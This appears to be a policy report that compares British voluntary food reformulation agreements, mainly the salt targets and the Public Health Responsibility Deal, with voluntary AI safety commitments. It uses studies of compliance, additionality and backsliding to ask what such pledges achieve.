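# What voluntary food reformulation agreements suggest about voluntary AI safety commitments

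## Food reformulation agreements and AI safety commitments

Food reformulation means changing a product's recipe to reduce something such as salt, sugar or trans fat. Since the early 2000s, governments in Britain and elsewhere have often pursued it through voluntary agreements, in which companies accept targets or promise actions but face no legal penalty for failing. Some of these agreements removed a good deal of salt or fat from the food supply. Many fell short, and several governments later turned to taxes or legal limits.

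Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have made similar promises since 2023. They have told governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, publish their findings, protect the models from theft and, under stated conditions, slow down or stop. When the companies made these promises, most also carried no legal penalty for breaking them. The food agreements are about twenty years older, so researchers have had time to measure their results, which offer some idea of what happens to this kind of promise after companies announce it.

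### Why governments want recipes changed

In most rich countries, the bulk of the salt is in the food before anyone sits down to eat it. Harnack's *Sources of Sodium in US Adults From 3 Geographic Regions* traced about 70% of intake of sodium, the part of salt that raises blood pressure, to factories, restaurants and other kitchens outside the home. Salt added during home cooking contributed 5.6% and salt added at the table 4.9%, so giving up the salt shaker would cut sodium intake by only about a twentieth. Manufacturers also add much of the sugar in soft drinks, breakfast cereals and flavoured yoghurt. Industrial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, entered the diet through the oils that manufacturers and restaurants chose.

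Cutting the salt in a bread recipe works on everyone who buys the bread, including people who would not hear, believe or keep following advice to eat less salt. The University of Oxford's *Researchers find reducing salt in everyday foods could prevent tens of thousands* (2026) describes a modelling study of what would have happened if the British food industry had met the government's salt targets for 2024. The average person's upper blood pressure reading would have dropped by about one point, too little for anyone to notice. Over 20 years, there would have been an estimated 103,000 fewer cases of ischaemic heart disease and 25,000 fewer strokes. These estimates are rough because they rely on a diet survey from 2018–19 and some outdated figures for the salt in foods.

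How much reformulation can reduce salt intake depends on where people get their salt. *Initiatives to Reduce the Content of Sodium in Food Products and Meals* reports that 75–80% comes from processed food and ready meals in developed countries, except in Czechia, Poland and Romania, where salt added in cooking is the largest source. *Developing Sodium Reduction Strategy* gives about 60% from processed food for South Africa and 39% for Mexican adults. In Uganda, where most meals are cooked at home, an agreement would probably do little even if every food manufacturer fully complied. In Britain or the United States, too, reformulation does not stop people from eating more of the product. The World Health Organization (WHO) warns in *Reformulation of food and beverage products for healthier diets* that bigger portions, or rising sales of other products, can cancel the gain.

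### From a company's own pledge to a legal limit

The loosest arrangement is a pledge that a company writes for itself, choosing the nutrient, the products, the amount and the date. In 2011, for example, Walmart, the largest American grocer, promised to cut the sodium, added sugar and trans fat in its store brands. In a partnership, a government or charity negotiates pledges with companies or draws up a list of pledges for them to choose from.

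A government can also set targets itself. In *Salt reduction targets for 2024*, Nicholas, Knowles and Rayson (2020) set out the fifth British series on behalf of Public Health England, then the government's public health agency. The average salt content of ordinary bread was to fall from 0.9 g per 100 g to 0.85 g, with no loaf above 1.01 g. The averages are weighted by sales, so popular loaves count for more. A business could say it had met the target for a category if 95% of its products or sales did so and it had tried to cut salt in the rest. Companies had no legal obligation to meet the targets, even though the targets read like regulation.

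A government can also require disclosure without regulating the recipe. In *Food*, a written parliamentary answer, the British health minister Merron (2026) repeated a commitment to make all large food businesses report on their healthy food sales. Labels work similarly, because a manufacturer may change the recipe rather than print a bad number. In *The effectiveness of mandatory v. voluntary food reformulation policies*, Gressier, Frost and colleagues (2024) report that such information policies had an 80% success rate in driving reformulation, compared with 62% for voluntary standards alone. They caution that the policies in their review are hard to compare, and that many of the studies could not separate the effects of one policy from those of others running at the same time.

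The remaining instruments are mandates, meaning legal duties backed by a penalty or a tax. Britain's soft drinks levy charges manufacturers according to sugar content, which gives them a reason to use less. Denmark limited trans fat by law in 2003. Argentina and South Africa set maximum salt levels for particular foods, backed by fines.

Counts of countries with mandatory and voluntary reformulation policies differ a lot. Gressier and colleagues listed 24 countries with mandatory policies and 36 with voluntary ones, including 16 with both. WHO counted 70 countries with at least one mandatory limit and only five with voluntary targets alone. Most of the gap concerns trans fat, for which WHO found mandatory limits in 61 countries and Gressier and colleagues in 16, probably because WHO credited a European Union rule to each member state. Every mandatory policy in Gressier and colleagues' table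 concerns salt or trans fat, and the governments that set reformulation standards for sugar had kept them voluntary.

*The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025) reports the usual case for voluntary partnerships, which is that they should be cheaper and quicker than legislation and draw on what companies know. The review covered seven partnerships and found mixed evidence that they had much effect. Companies also have a reason to sign, since doing so may head off a law. The prospect of a law if the agreement fails (the background threat) does affect how companies behave, though *Industry Self-regulation* (Global Food Research Program, 2020), a brief that is sharply hostile to the industry, probably goes too far in treating heading off laws as the main purpose of food pledges.

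### What AI companies have promised

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists the main cases of self-regulation in frontier AI: the commitments companies made at the White House in 2023, individual companies' safety policies, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and voluntary use of a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. These measures rely on reputation, contracts and pressure from one party on another for enforcement.

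AI companies make a few kinds of safety promises. A company may promise to test a model before release, for instance to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It may promise security, above all for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. It may promise to report its test results and what the model can and cannot do. It may also promise to slow or stop, usually on the condition that tests show a certain ability and the safeguards are not ready. In that case, the company will not release the model, or will not train a stronger one.

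Testing AI models and reporting the results is more like measuring the salt in bread and printing the amount on the packet than like removing salt. Only a promise to withhold or change a model affects the product itself, as reformulation does, and that promise could also cost a company the most.

Most of these commitments belong near the loose end of the range, since no government has given the companies a figure like 0.85 g. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the arrangement as circular because the companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition, and interpret the results. Voluntary commitments can still have legal consequences, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a public promise. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* points out that this covers promises to follow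 voluntary principles. The Commission has brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to comply with transatlantic privacy schemes. However, this power would not oblige a company to make a demanding promise.

### Keeping a promise and changing nothing

*Compliance* means doing what a commitment requires by its deadline. A baker complied with the British target if its bread averaged no more than 0.85 g of salt per 100 g by 2024. An AI company complies with a promise of outside testing if outsiders test the model before its release.

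A company's compliance with a voluntary target doesn't show whether it did anything new. The British salt target for ham was 1.63 g per 100 g in both the series for 2017 and the series for 2024. A company whose ham already met the old target could meet the new one without changing anything, and truthfully report full compliance. Similarly, an AI company can promise to run tests that its engineers already run on every model.

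An agreement's effect is the difference between what happened and the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without it. The calories, sugar and sodium in Walmart customers' purchases declined after the company launched its initiative in 2011, but the Global Food Research Program notes that they had been declining since the early 2000s and that the decline seemed to slow after the launch. The counterfactual in this case is a continuation of the earlier trend. For an AI company, it is the testing the company would have done anyway to avoid an embarrassing failure or to satisfy business customers.

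*Additionality* is the part of a company's action that would not have happened without the agreement. If a soup maker had planned to cut salt by 5% but cut it by 8% because it signed, the additional cut is three percentage points. If an AI developer already tested for hacking ability and began testing for biological risks because of a pledge, only the biological tests are additional.

Researchers can't observe what companies would have done without a voluntary agreement, so they have to estimate it. The Public Health Responsibility Deal was a set of voluntary pledges launched in 2011. In *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) read the plans that companies had filed under the Deal and judged whether each planned action could have come from it or was already happening. They took the plans at face value, which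 by their own account biased the results in the companies' favour, but still judged 37% of the actions to be clearly under way already and another 37% possibly so.

Legal limits do not guarantee additional reformulation either. Argentina took its mandatory salt limits from an earlier voluntary scheme, and Gressier and colleagues report that 85% of products already complied when the law came in, rising to 90% four years later. South Africa set stricter limits and had 72% compliance after three years. A compliance rate reflects the ease of the target at least as much as the companies' effort.

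A pledge that only describes current practice can still be useful. Without it, a company under pressure from rivals might have dropped its safety tests the next year, and a public promise makes that harder to do quietly. The pledge's effect would then come later, and an evaluator who looks only at the date of signing would miss it. But the same defence can be made for any empty pledge, and only the company's later conduct can show whether it was true.

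Voluntary commitments also differ in who checks them. A *self-report* is a company's own account of whether it kept a commitment, such as a food company's yearly progress report under the Responsibility Deal or an AI developer's published description of its safety tests. *Independent verification* is a check by someone the company does not control, using evidence the company did not select. For bread, a researcher can buy loaves in ordinary shops and send them to a laboratory. For AI, an outside evaluator would have to choose the tests, run them on the model that customers get, and be able to publish without the company's approval.

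For food, WHO recommends independent monitoring over self-assessment, and France has an official observatory that follows up food companies' commitments. Much outside scrutiny of AI companies falls between independent monitoring and self-assessment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) was an outside assessment, but it scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, so the companies had decided what evidence was available. *Beyond Training* finds that several ways of verifying AI governance cannot work under pure self-regulation because they need a trusted third party to vouch for the result, though it allows that an industry consortium could set one up.

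*Backsliding* is weakening, delaying or dropping a commitment after making it. Governments do it as well as companies. South Africa delayed its second salt deadline by a year to give manufacturers more time. An AI company would be backsliding if it promised to pause at a stated level of danger and later rewrote the promise as an aspiration. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, AI companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and when one lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

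### Why compare food with AI

The main reason for the comparison is that the incentives look alike. A manufacturer that reformulates its products has to pay for research and changes to the production line, and small firms may lack the staff for it. The Oxford modelling study put the savings to the National Health Service at £1.0 billion, but manufacturers receive none of that money. Safety testing takes up an AI company's staff, computing power and time, while many of the people it protects will never be customers.

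Competition makes voluntary commitments harder to keep. A baker who cuts salt alone may lose customers to competitors who sell saltier bread, which is why food companies care whether the rules bind everyone. Similarly, an AI developer that delays a model for safety reasons risks losing customers to a faster competitor.

Companies in both fields also hold much of the technical knowledge. Salt slows bacterial growth as well as adding flavour, and the manufacturer usually knows best how much salt a recipe can lose. Argentina's food industry helped design the standards that later became law, which were achievable but which researchers later judged too easy. AI companies know more than any government about what their models can do, and they could similarly influence which tests count as sufficient.

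No published study appears to have tested whether the food record predicts anything about AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make the nearest comparison in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power. They chose those industries partly because industry consortia there had been key to improving safety, so their cases lean towards success, whereas the food record also includes plenty of failures. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) modelled a race between developers who could act independently or enter a binding agreement to act safely. Commitments led to good outcomes in every version of the race, but the model included sanctions, from peers or an institution, for developers who broke the agreement. Most of the food agreements had no such sanctions.

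As an analogy, food reformulation agreements can suggest what to look for in AI safety commitments, but they cannot prove that it is there. A laboratory can measure the salt in a loaf of bread, but there is no equally settled way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

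## UK salt targets before and after 2011

Britain has asked its food companies to cut salt under two sets of terms. From 2003 to 2010, an independent agency set the targets and ministers threatened to legislate if companies ignored them. From 2011, a new government dropped the threat and gave companies more say over the targets. The companies and the foods stayed much the same, so the switch is about the closest the food record comes to a test of whether the terms of a voluntary agreement matter. The main attempt to measure the difference is a study that Anthony Laverty and colleagues published in July 2019 in the *Journal of Epidemiology & Community Health*. They concluded that the looser terms harmed the health of thousands of people, but a survey published the next year makes that conclusion harder to accept in full.

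### How the Food Standards Agency ran the programme

The government set up the Food Standards Agency (FSA) in 2000 to deal with mad cow disease, made it responsible for nutrition as well, and kept it outside ministers' direct control. *Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015) gives the fullest account of the FSA's salt programme. Its authors are campaigners as well as researchers, and MacGregor chaired Consensus Action on Salt and Health (CASH), a charity that helped design the programme, so their praise for it needs some discounting.

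In 2003, the government's scientific advisers on nutrition reported strong evidence that salt raises blood pressure and endorsed a maximum average intake of 6 g a day, roughly a teaspoon. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) decided to reach that level through cuts small enough that shoppers would not notice them. In 2005, it drew up targets for 85 categories of food, each requiring a cut of around 10–20%, and in 2006 it published them with a deadline of 2010. It planned to meet the companies after two years, review their progress and set another cut of 10–20%, due two years after the first. It did this in 2008, with a new deadline of 2012, and meant to keep going until the average adult ate no more than 6 g a day. Companies reported no loss of sales.

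The FSA discussed the targets with the industry at length but made the decisions itself. Laverty and colleagues say companies had almost no role in forming the policy. They also report that ministers repeatedly threatened to make the targets compulsory if companies did not comply, but they do not measure how seriously companies took the threats.

To see whether the programme was working, the FSA tracked the salt in processed food, commissioned surveys of how much salt people were eating, and published the results. The surveys seem to have been stronger than the tracking of food. *Salt targets 2017*, a Public Health England report by Tedstone, Nicholas and colleagues (2018), states that nobody had yet systematically assessed the programme's effect on the salt content of foods. Until then, according to the trade news site Just Food, the industry had reported its own progress towards the targets.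 The FSA could therefore independently check whether the country was eating less salt, but was much less able to tell which companies had done their share.

### Recipes or shoppers

The salt content of bread, the largest source of salt in the British diet, fell by about 20% between 2001 and 2011. People might also have eaten less salt because they switched to different food, especially as the government ran a public awareness campaign from 2004 to 2009. Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2016), in *The importance of product reformulation versus consumer choice in improving diet quality*, separated the effects of reformulation and switching using records of the groceries that 15,000 to 25,000 British households bought between 2005 and 2011. For example, they counted a household's move from salted to unsalted butter as switching, and a cut in the salt content of the butter it already bought as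 reformulation.

Changes to recipes accounted for the entire reduction in salt, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies summary *Product reformulation effective in reducing dietary salt intake*. The average salt content of the groceries fell by 5.1%, and would have fallen by 6.5% if shoppers had not switched towards saltier products. Most of the reduction came from bread, condiments, breakfast cereals, biscuits, pastry and pies. The researchers found little evidence that the awareness campaign had helped, though they acknowledge that shoppers might have switched further without it.

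This is good evidence that companies produced the early fall, but the method can't show whether they acted because of the targets. Intake also fell less than campaigners' figures suggest. MacGregor and his co-authors report that average intake fell by 15%, from 9.5 g a day in 2003 to 8.1 g in 2011. Public Health England reports a fall of about 3%, from 8.8 g in 2005/06 to 8.5 g in 2011. The starting years differ, and official statisticians have adjusted the older results for changes in laboratory instruments, which probably explains some of the gap. A 5% cut in the salt content of groceries fits the official figures better than the campaigners'.

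### What changed in 2011

Andrew Lansley became health secretary in 2010 and moved responsibility for nutrition from the FSA to his own department. Under the FSA's cycle, new targets for 2014 were due in 2010, but nobody set them. In 2011, Lansley launched the Responsibility Deal, with its self-reported pledges. MacGregor and colleagues report that he also wanted to scrap the 2012 targets and kept them only after CASH lobbied him.

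The department did not agree to set new targets until 2013, after Lansley had left. It published them in 2014, with a deadline of 2017, and many were weaker than it had first suggested. Until then, companies that had met their 2012 targets had no new ones to work towards, and the department did little about those that had missed theirs. MacGregor and his co-authors estimate that Britain lost four years of progress, which would have cut salt intake by 0.9 g a day and prevented about 6,000 deaths. The estimate assumes that progress stopped completely and that intake would otherwise have kept falling as fast as their own figures suggest, so it is best read as an upper limit.

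Britain therefore lost the independent agency, the threat of a law, the common reporting format and the two-year cycle of new targets at about the same time. Even if the switch slowed progress, we can't tell which of these losses was responsible. The case is therefore of little help to a government that wants to choose only one of the FSA's methods to use with AI companies.

### What Laverty and colleagues estimated

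Laverty and colleagues combined three methods. Their raw data were urine samples from five surveys of adults aged 19 to 64, dated 2000/01, 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2014. About 93% of the sodium a person eats leaves the body in urine, so a laboratory can estimate salt intake from all the urine a volunteer passes in 24 hours. Volunteers also swallow tablets of a marker substance called PABA. If too little of it turns up in the urine, the volunteer probably missed a collection, and the researchers discard the sample. The method is tedious, but it captures restaurant meals and salt added at the table, which people tend to leave out of food diaries.

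They then ran an interrupted time series analysis, which fits one trend to the results before a policy change and another to the results after it, and compares the slopes. Men's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 g a year before 2011 and by 0.11 g a year afterwards. Women's fell by 0.12 g a year before 2011 and by 0.07 g a year afterwards. Over the seven years from 2011 to 2018, men's daily intake would have fallen by 1.40 g at the old rate and by 0.77 g at the new one. The difference is 0.63 g, about a tenth of the recommended daily maximum. For women, it is 0.35 g.

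To estimate how much illness this gap caused, the team used a microsimulation, a computer model of many invented people who resemble the English population in age, sex, deprivation and health. They relied on published research for how salt affects blood pressure and how blood pressure affects heart disease and stroke, with a typical delay of five years. They ran the model once with salt intake falling at the old rate and once at the new rate, and took the difference between the two runs as the estimated harm.

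The team estimated that the 2011 change had led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2018. For 2019 to 2025, they projected another 26,000 and 3,800 cases if nothing changed. The estimates are imprecise. The middle half of the model's results for cardiovascular cases up to 2018 ran from 6,700 to 13,000. For cardiovascular deaths, the central estimate was 710 extra deaths, but the middle half ran from 510 fewer to 2,300 more, so it is unclear whether the change had increased these deaths by then.

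### Whether the switch caused the slowdown

The change in slope rests on very little data. Only two of the five surveys came after the switch, and one of those took place in 2011, the year the Responsibility Deal began, when companies had hardly had time to respond. The earlier slope starts from the 2000/01 survey, before the FSA's programme existed, so it reflects more than the FSA's performance. The study also had no comparison country, so it could not detect whether the fall in salt intake also slowed in similar countries at the same time. If it did, the cause would probably lie outside British politics. Laverty and colleagues say they cannot show that the Deal caused the slowdown.

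The counterfactual assumes that, under the old terms, average intake would have kept falling by the same amount every year and reached 5.8 g by 2025, below the official goal. Few programmes keep up their early pace for that long. When the team assumed a decline that gradually flattened, reaching 6.6 g by 2025, the estimate of extra cardiovascular cases up to 2018 dropped from 9,900 to 6,100, and the projection for 2019 to 2025 dropped from 26,000 to 14,000. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, the physiologist Alun Hughes called the straight-line decline plausible but impossible to verify.

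The most serious problem arrived eight months after the study, when Ashford, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*, reported the 2018/19 urine survey and reanalysed the official series from 2005/06 onwards. The table shows their results for the larger surveys as geometric means, which give less weight to the few people who eat a great deal of salt and so are lower than ordinary averages.

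| Survey | Participants | All adults (g/day) | Men (g/day) | Women (g/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 445 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| 2008/09 | 688 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2011/12 | 725 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 2014 | 689 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| 2018/19 | 596 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 6.8 |

The only statistically significant drop in salt intake came between 2005/06 and 2008/09, and intake then stayed roughly flat until 2018/19. If that is right, intake stopped falling about two years before Lansley took office, while the FSA was still in charge of the targets, and the Responsibility Deal did not interrupt a steady decline.

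But these surveys are too imprecise to settle the date. The 2018/19 survey was only large enough to detect a change of about 0.5 g a day from the previous survey, and the difference between Laverty's two slopes for men adds up to less than 0.3 g a day between 2011 and 2014. The survey teams also recruited people by dialling random telephone numbers in 2011 and 2014, but from an existing health survey in 2005/06 and 2018/19. Intake could have kept falling slowly until 2010 without the fall showing up in the results.

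The new survey also suggests that Laverty and colleagues may have underestimated the harm. They assumed that salt intake would keep falling after 2014, only more slowly, and it didn't. If the FSA's programme would have kept the earlier decline going, their estimate is too low. The surveys are much stronger evidence that nothing restarted the decline after 2011 than that the switch stopped it.

Food diaries suggest more progress. Gressier, Sassi and Frost (2021), in *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, compared UK diaries from 2008/09 and 2016/17. Sodium per 100 g of food and drink fell by 17%, and recipe changes accounted for about three-quarters of the fall. That would mean companies kept cutting salt under the Responsibility Deal. But people leave things out of food diaries, and these diaries did not specifically ask about table salt. The official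 food composition database is also updated with a delay, so some of the cuts may date from before 2008. Urine samples are a better guide to how much salt people ate. Recipes may still have improved, as the diaries suggest, if people made up the difference with salt from elsewhere.

### The argument that the easy cuts came first

Some critics think salt reduction would have slowed under any government. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the nutritionist Tom Sanders, who has consulted for food companies, said that salt reduction had run into trouble because many people find unsalted food unpalatable and because salt helps preserve food. On this view, the easy cuts, such as taking a little salt out of bread, had already been made under the FSA, so its successors faced harder ones.

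The later compliance figures partly support this. By 2017, the industry had met the average targets for breakfast cereals, baked beans and pizzas but none of those for meat products, where salt is also a preservative. MacGregor and his co-authors complain that the health department refused to pay for research into how little salt would keep meat safe, so nobody could be sure how much of the difficulty in cutting salt was real.

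Some companies did much better than others with the same food, and technical limits can't explain the difference. Tedstone and colleagues found that supermarkets' own-label products met 73% of the average targets for 2017, while manufacturers' brands met 37%. *Salt targets 2017* (Niblett, Coyle and colleagues, 2020), a second progress report, named individual companies for the first time. In 2018, baked beans in tomato sauce averaged 0.41 g of salt per 100 g at Asda, a supermarket, and 0.65 g at Princes, a manufacturer, against a maximum target of 0.56 g. Soup averaged 0.46 g at Tesco and 0.71 g at Princes. Brands may have more reason to fear that loyal customers will notice a change in taste. But if Asda can sell beans with a third less salt than Princes, Princes has probably not reached the technical limit.

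### The targets since 2014

The 2014 targets covered 76 groups of food, with a separate set for restaurants and takeaways. Public Health England's first check, in 2018, used commercial data on what households bought rather than companies' own reports. Products sold in shops had met 52% of the average targets, although the agency counted a target as met if the average was no more than 5% above it. Action on Salt, a campaign group, called the results a "national tragedy", while the manufacturers' trade body saw "good progress".

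A year later, companies had met 28 of the 52 average targets that Niblett and colleagues could assess, the same number as the year before. Supermarkets had met four more and manufacturers two fewer. Recipes also seem to have stopped changing. *Changes in the salt content of packaged foods sold in supermarkets*, a University of Oxford study, found no overall change in sales-weighted average salt content from 2015 to 2020, according to Medical Xpress (2022). This fits with the food diaries if companies made most of their cuts before 2015.

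The 2014 targets expired at the end of 2017 and were not replaced for nearly three years. In 2019, the government relaxed its goal for average salt intake from 6 g a day to 7 g, at least as an interim ambition. The targets for 2024 followed in September 2020. They covered 84 food groups, eight of them new, and Nicholas and colleagues acknowledged that some of the levels were aspirational and would need technical solutions.

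Even full compliance with the targets might not have cut salt intake enough. The University of Oxford modelling study estimated that meeting every target would have cut average intake by 1.12 g a day. Average intake was 8.4 g a day in the latest urine survey (9.2 g for men and 7.6 g for women), so a cut of that size would have left it at about 7.3 g. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because the modelling study relied on food diaries and could not include every category of food.

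It is unclear how many of the 2024 targets companies met. Public Health England had expected to publish a progress report in 2022, but in an undated written parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, the health department said it had no confirmed date for the report. The Medical Republic's *Is our salt reduction program working?* states that the industry missed the 2024 targets, but it also wrongly states that the industry met the 2017 ones. FoodBev Media's *UK food manufacturers cut salt, sugar and calories by nearly a fifth* reports a claim by the manufacturers' trade body that branded groceries contributed almost a fifth less salt than five years earlier. That contribution would also fall if shoppers bought fewer branded products.

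When a member of the House of Lords asked in January 2026 how the government was evaluating the programme, Merron cited salt cuts of up to 20% in some products but gave no results for the 2024 targets. She said the department was still planning how to monitor salt in food, and that the promised duty to report healthy food sales would cover salty foods. On 12 November, the Obesity Health Alliance complained in *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time* (2026) that ministers had not yet published even the consultation on that duty.

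The next urine survey will take even longer. Merron told Parliament that it would start in late 2026 and the results would come out in 2029, five years after the deadline for the targets and ten years after volunteers last gave samples.

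## The Public Health Responsibility Deal in England

The Responsibility Deal covered more than salt. The Department of Health launched it in March 2011 to get companies to act on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, and by spring 2015 it had 781 members. Andrew Lansley promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Urine surveys measure salt intake, so they can't show whether the rest of the Deal brought the progress he promised. A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine instead examined the pledges to see whether they committed companies to anything they weren't already doing.

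### Who wrote the pledges

A plenary group chaired by the health secretary oversaw the Deal, and a network for each subject wrote the pledges. In September 2013, 16 of the plenary group's 21 members came from industry, two from charities and similar bodies, two from government and one from a university, according to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018), the overview of the London team's evaluation. Eleven of the alcohol network's 15 members, including its chair, came from drinks companies or their trade associations.

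The food network was more balanced on paper. An academic chaired its steering group, which reserved three seats for public-interest organisations and six for industry. But Panjwani and Caraher (2014) report in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* that by July 2013 only one of the three public-interest seats was occupied. The Food Standards Agency, which had years of experience negotiating salt targets, did not attend even as an observer.

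*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Petticrew, Eastmure and colleagues, 2013) describes the terms of membership. Every organisation signed five very general commitments, such as encouraging people to eat a healthier diet, and at least one specific pledge, but could ignore the other pledges. It then filed a delivery plan explaining what it would do and was supposed to report its progress every spring. The department published the plans and reports on a website, but had no penalty for companies that broke a pledge or stayed out.

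By the end of 2013, the Responsibility Deal had eight food pledges, covering salt, calories, saturated fat, trans fat, fruit and vegetables, and labelling. Most came with a list of suggested actions to choose from. A company that signed the calorie pledge could change its recipes or shrink its portions, but it could also pay for healthy-eating sessions in local schools.

### How the calorie pledge lost its requirements

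The calorie pledge was meant to help cut the nation's intake by five billion calories a day, or about 100 per person. Panjwani and Caraher obtained drafts of the pledge through freedom of information requests. The version the steering group approved in autumn 2011 required companies to take actions that were new or significantly enhanced what they already did, and that were large enough to make a significant impact. It also required them to report figures, such as the number of products changed.

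The department then consulted a "wider food network", which it later described as mainly the food and drink businesses it hoped would sign. By the launch in March 2012, all of these requirements had gone. "Education and information" now counted as a way to keep the pledge, and the only compulsory report was a description of at most 500 words. One change made the pledge stricter by requiring actions linked to the company's core business. The steering group had also discussed setting targets for each company and measuring a baseline, but did neither.

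No record exists of who asked for the changes. Panjwani and Caraher suspect the industry, because the changes suited it. That is a reasonable guess given who was consulted, but officials might also have loosened the pledge themselves to attract more signatures. After the changes, a company could keep the pledge by describing its existing business.

### What companies chose

Companies could choose which pledges to sign, so they could avoid the ones that would cost them most. Most of the restaurant chains that agreed to print calories on their menus did not sign the pledge to reduce calories. The Children's Food Campaign, an advocacy group, complained that Burger King, KFC, McDonald's and Pizza Hut had not signed the salt pledge, and that Birds Eye had signed no pledges. In *The Irresponsibility Deal?* (2011), it also listed businesses that had signed pledges with little or no relevance to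 their products.

Across the Deal, members preferred to give people information rather than change what they sold. About 75% of the alcohol pledges aimed to inform drinkers or give them more choice, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response* (2015). The evaluators' reviews of earlier research found that such measures usually have limited effects. For food, the reviews favoured changing prices and restricting marketing. However, the food network never produced a pledge to restrict marketing, so companies could not choose one, and the food pledges mentioned price only for fruit and vegetables.

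Companies' preference for providing information is less clear under the salt, calorie and saturated fat pledges, where reformulation was the most common action in their plans. Under the calorie pledge, 64% of signatories listed it. But when Panjwani and Caraher excluded actions that were already under way, only about a third of the remaining 102 involved reformulation or smaller portions. Another 26% involved new lower-calorie products, which reduce calories only if people buy them instead of the old ones, and about 20% involved information.

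Companies told the evaluators that they had joined mainly to show corporate responsibility and improve their reputations. Avoiding regulation mattered less, which makes sense if they did not expect any. Some food companies told the press that they would have preferred regulation, because it would have applied to their competitors too.

### The health bodies that left

Six health organisations refused to sign the Deal before it began. They included the British Medical Association, the Royal College of Physicians and Alcohol Concern, and all six had taken part in discussions about the alcohol pledges. In a joint statement, published in the Royal College of Physicians' *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal*, they objected that the pledges were not specific or measurable and that the government had not said what it would do if the pledges failed. They asked for a firm commitment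 to consider regulation after an agreed period. Cancer Research UK (2011) signed but warned that more needed to be done.

The second walkout came in July 2013, after the government shelved plans for a minimum price for alcohol. The Grocer, a trade magazine, reported that Cancer Research UK, the Faculty of Public Health (a professional body) and the UK Health Forum had left the alcohol network. The Faculty also left the food network. The Association of Directors of Public Health, which represented nearly all the country's public health directors, followed.

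Minimum pricing had never been part of the Deal, so the second walkout is weak evidence about whether the pledges were working, although the Faculty also complained that private interests came first and that nobody had shown the Deal to be faster than legislation. The 2011 objections are more useful because they concerned the design of the pledges, and the evaluators later encountered the same problems. The departures left fewer people inside the Deal with a reason to press companies for more.

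### How much of it was new

The Department of Health paid for the evaluation, which ran from 2012 to 2015, but the London team worked independently. They interviewed people involved in the Deal, studied how individual organisations carried out their pledges, reviewed the evidence for each type of action, and analysed delivery plans and progress reports. They also looked at similar agreements abroad and at press coverage of the Deal.

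Petticrew and colleagues did not try to measure the Deal's overall effect on health. It covered the whole country, so there was no obvious comparison group, and nobody had recorded what companies were doing before it started. Any effect on disease would also have taken years to appear. They found most pledges too vague, or too loosely connected to health, to evaluate individually.

The team therefore estimated additionality from the delivery plans. Two researchers read each plan separately and then agreed on a code, bringing in a third researcher if they couldn't agree. A plan to increase the vegetables in a company's dishes by 10% by a given date would count as likely to be due to the Deal. A plan from a company that had already cut saturated fat in 80% of its products and promised to do the rest would fall in the middle group, potentially due to the Deal. A company that wrote "We have been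 reducing calories in our products for years" would count as already acting.

Knai and colleagues applied this method to 312 actions in the food plans. Three other studies did the same for alcohol (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*), exercise (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015, *Getting England to be more physically active*) and health at work (Knai, Scott and colleagues, 2016, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*).

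| Network | Likely due to the Deal | Potentially due to the Deal | Already done or under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Alcohol | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| Physical activity | 15% | 34% | 52% |
| Health at work | 7% | 36% | 57% |

On the evaluators' coding, the Deal could have prompted anywhere from 26% to 63% of the food actions, depending on how many actions in the middle group are attributed to it. People often quote the 26% as if it were the upper limit. The evaluators describe the middle group as "potentially" due to the Deal in one place and "possibly" already under way in another. Their 2018 overview states that the large majority of actions in all four networks appeared to be under way anyway. For food, that is true only if nearly all of the middle group would have happened without the Deal.

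The codes are also uncertain because they depend on how companies wrote their plans, and many companies had little guidance on what to write. Taking the plans at face value probably made the Deal look better than it was overall, but a company proud of its record might have written mostly about past achievements, even if the Deal had led it to do more.

The team checked its method by comparing 27 alcohol plans it had coded as nothing new with the companies' later progress reports, and 26 matched. This shows that companies described their actions consistently, but it doesn't show what they would have done without the Deal. The team did not run the same check on plans it had coded as new.

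The percentages also give every action equal weight, so a leaflet counts as much as a new recipe for a best-selling soup. Even a precise figure for the share of actions that the Deal prompted would not show how much salt or sugar it removed from food.

Still, the Deal probably did not prompt most of what companies listed. One business interviewee said of the pledges that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". The clearest case is the salt pledge, where nearly half of the signatories listed reformulation and the evaluators judged none of it likely to be due to the Deal. This is unsurprising, since the pledge asked companies to meet targets for 2012 that the Food Standards Agency had set before the Deal existed.

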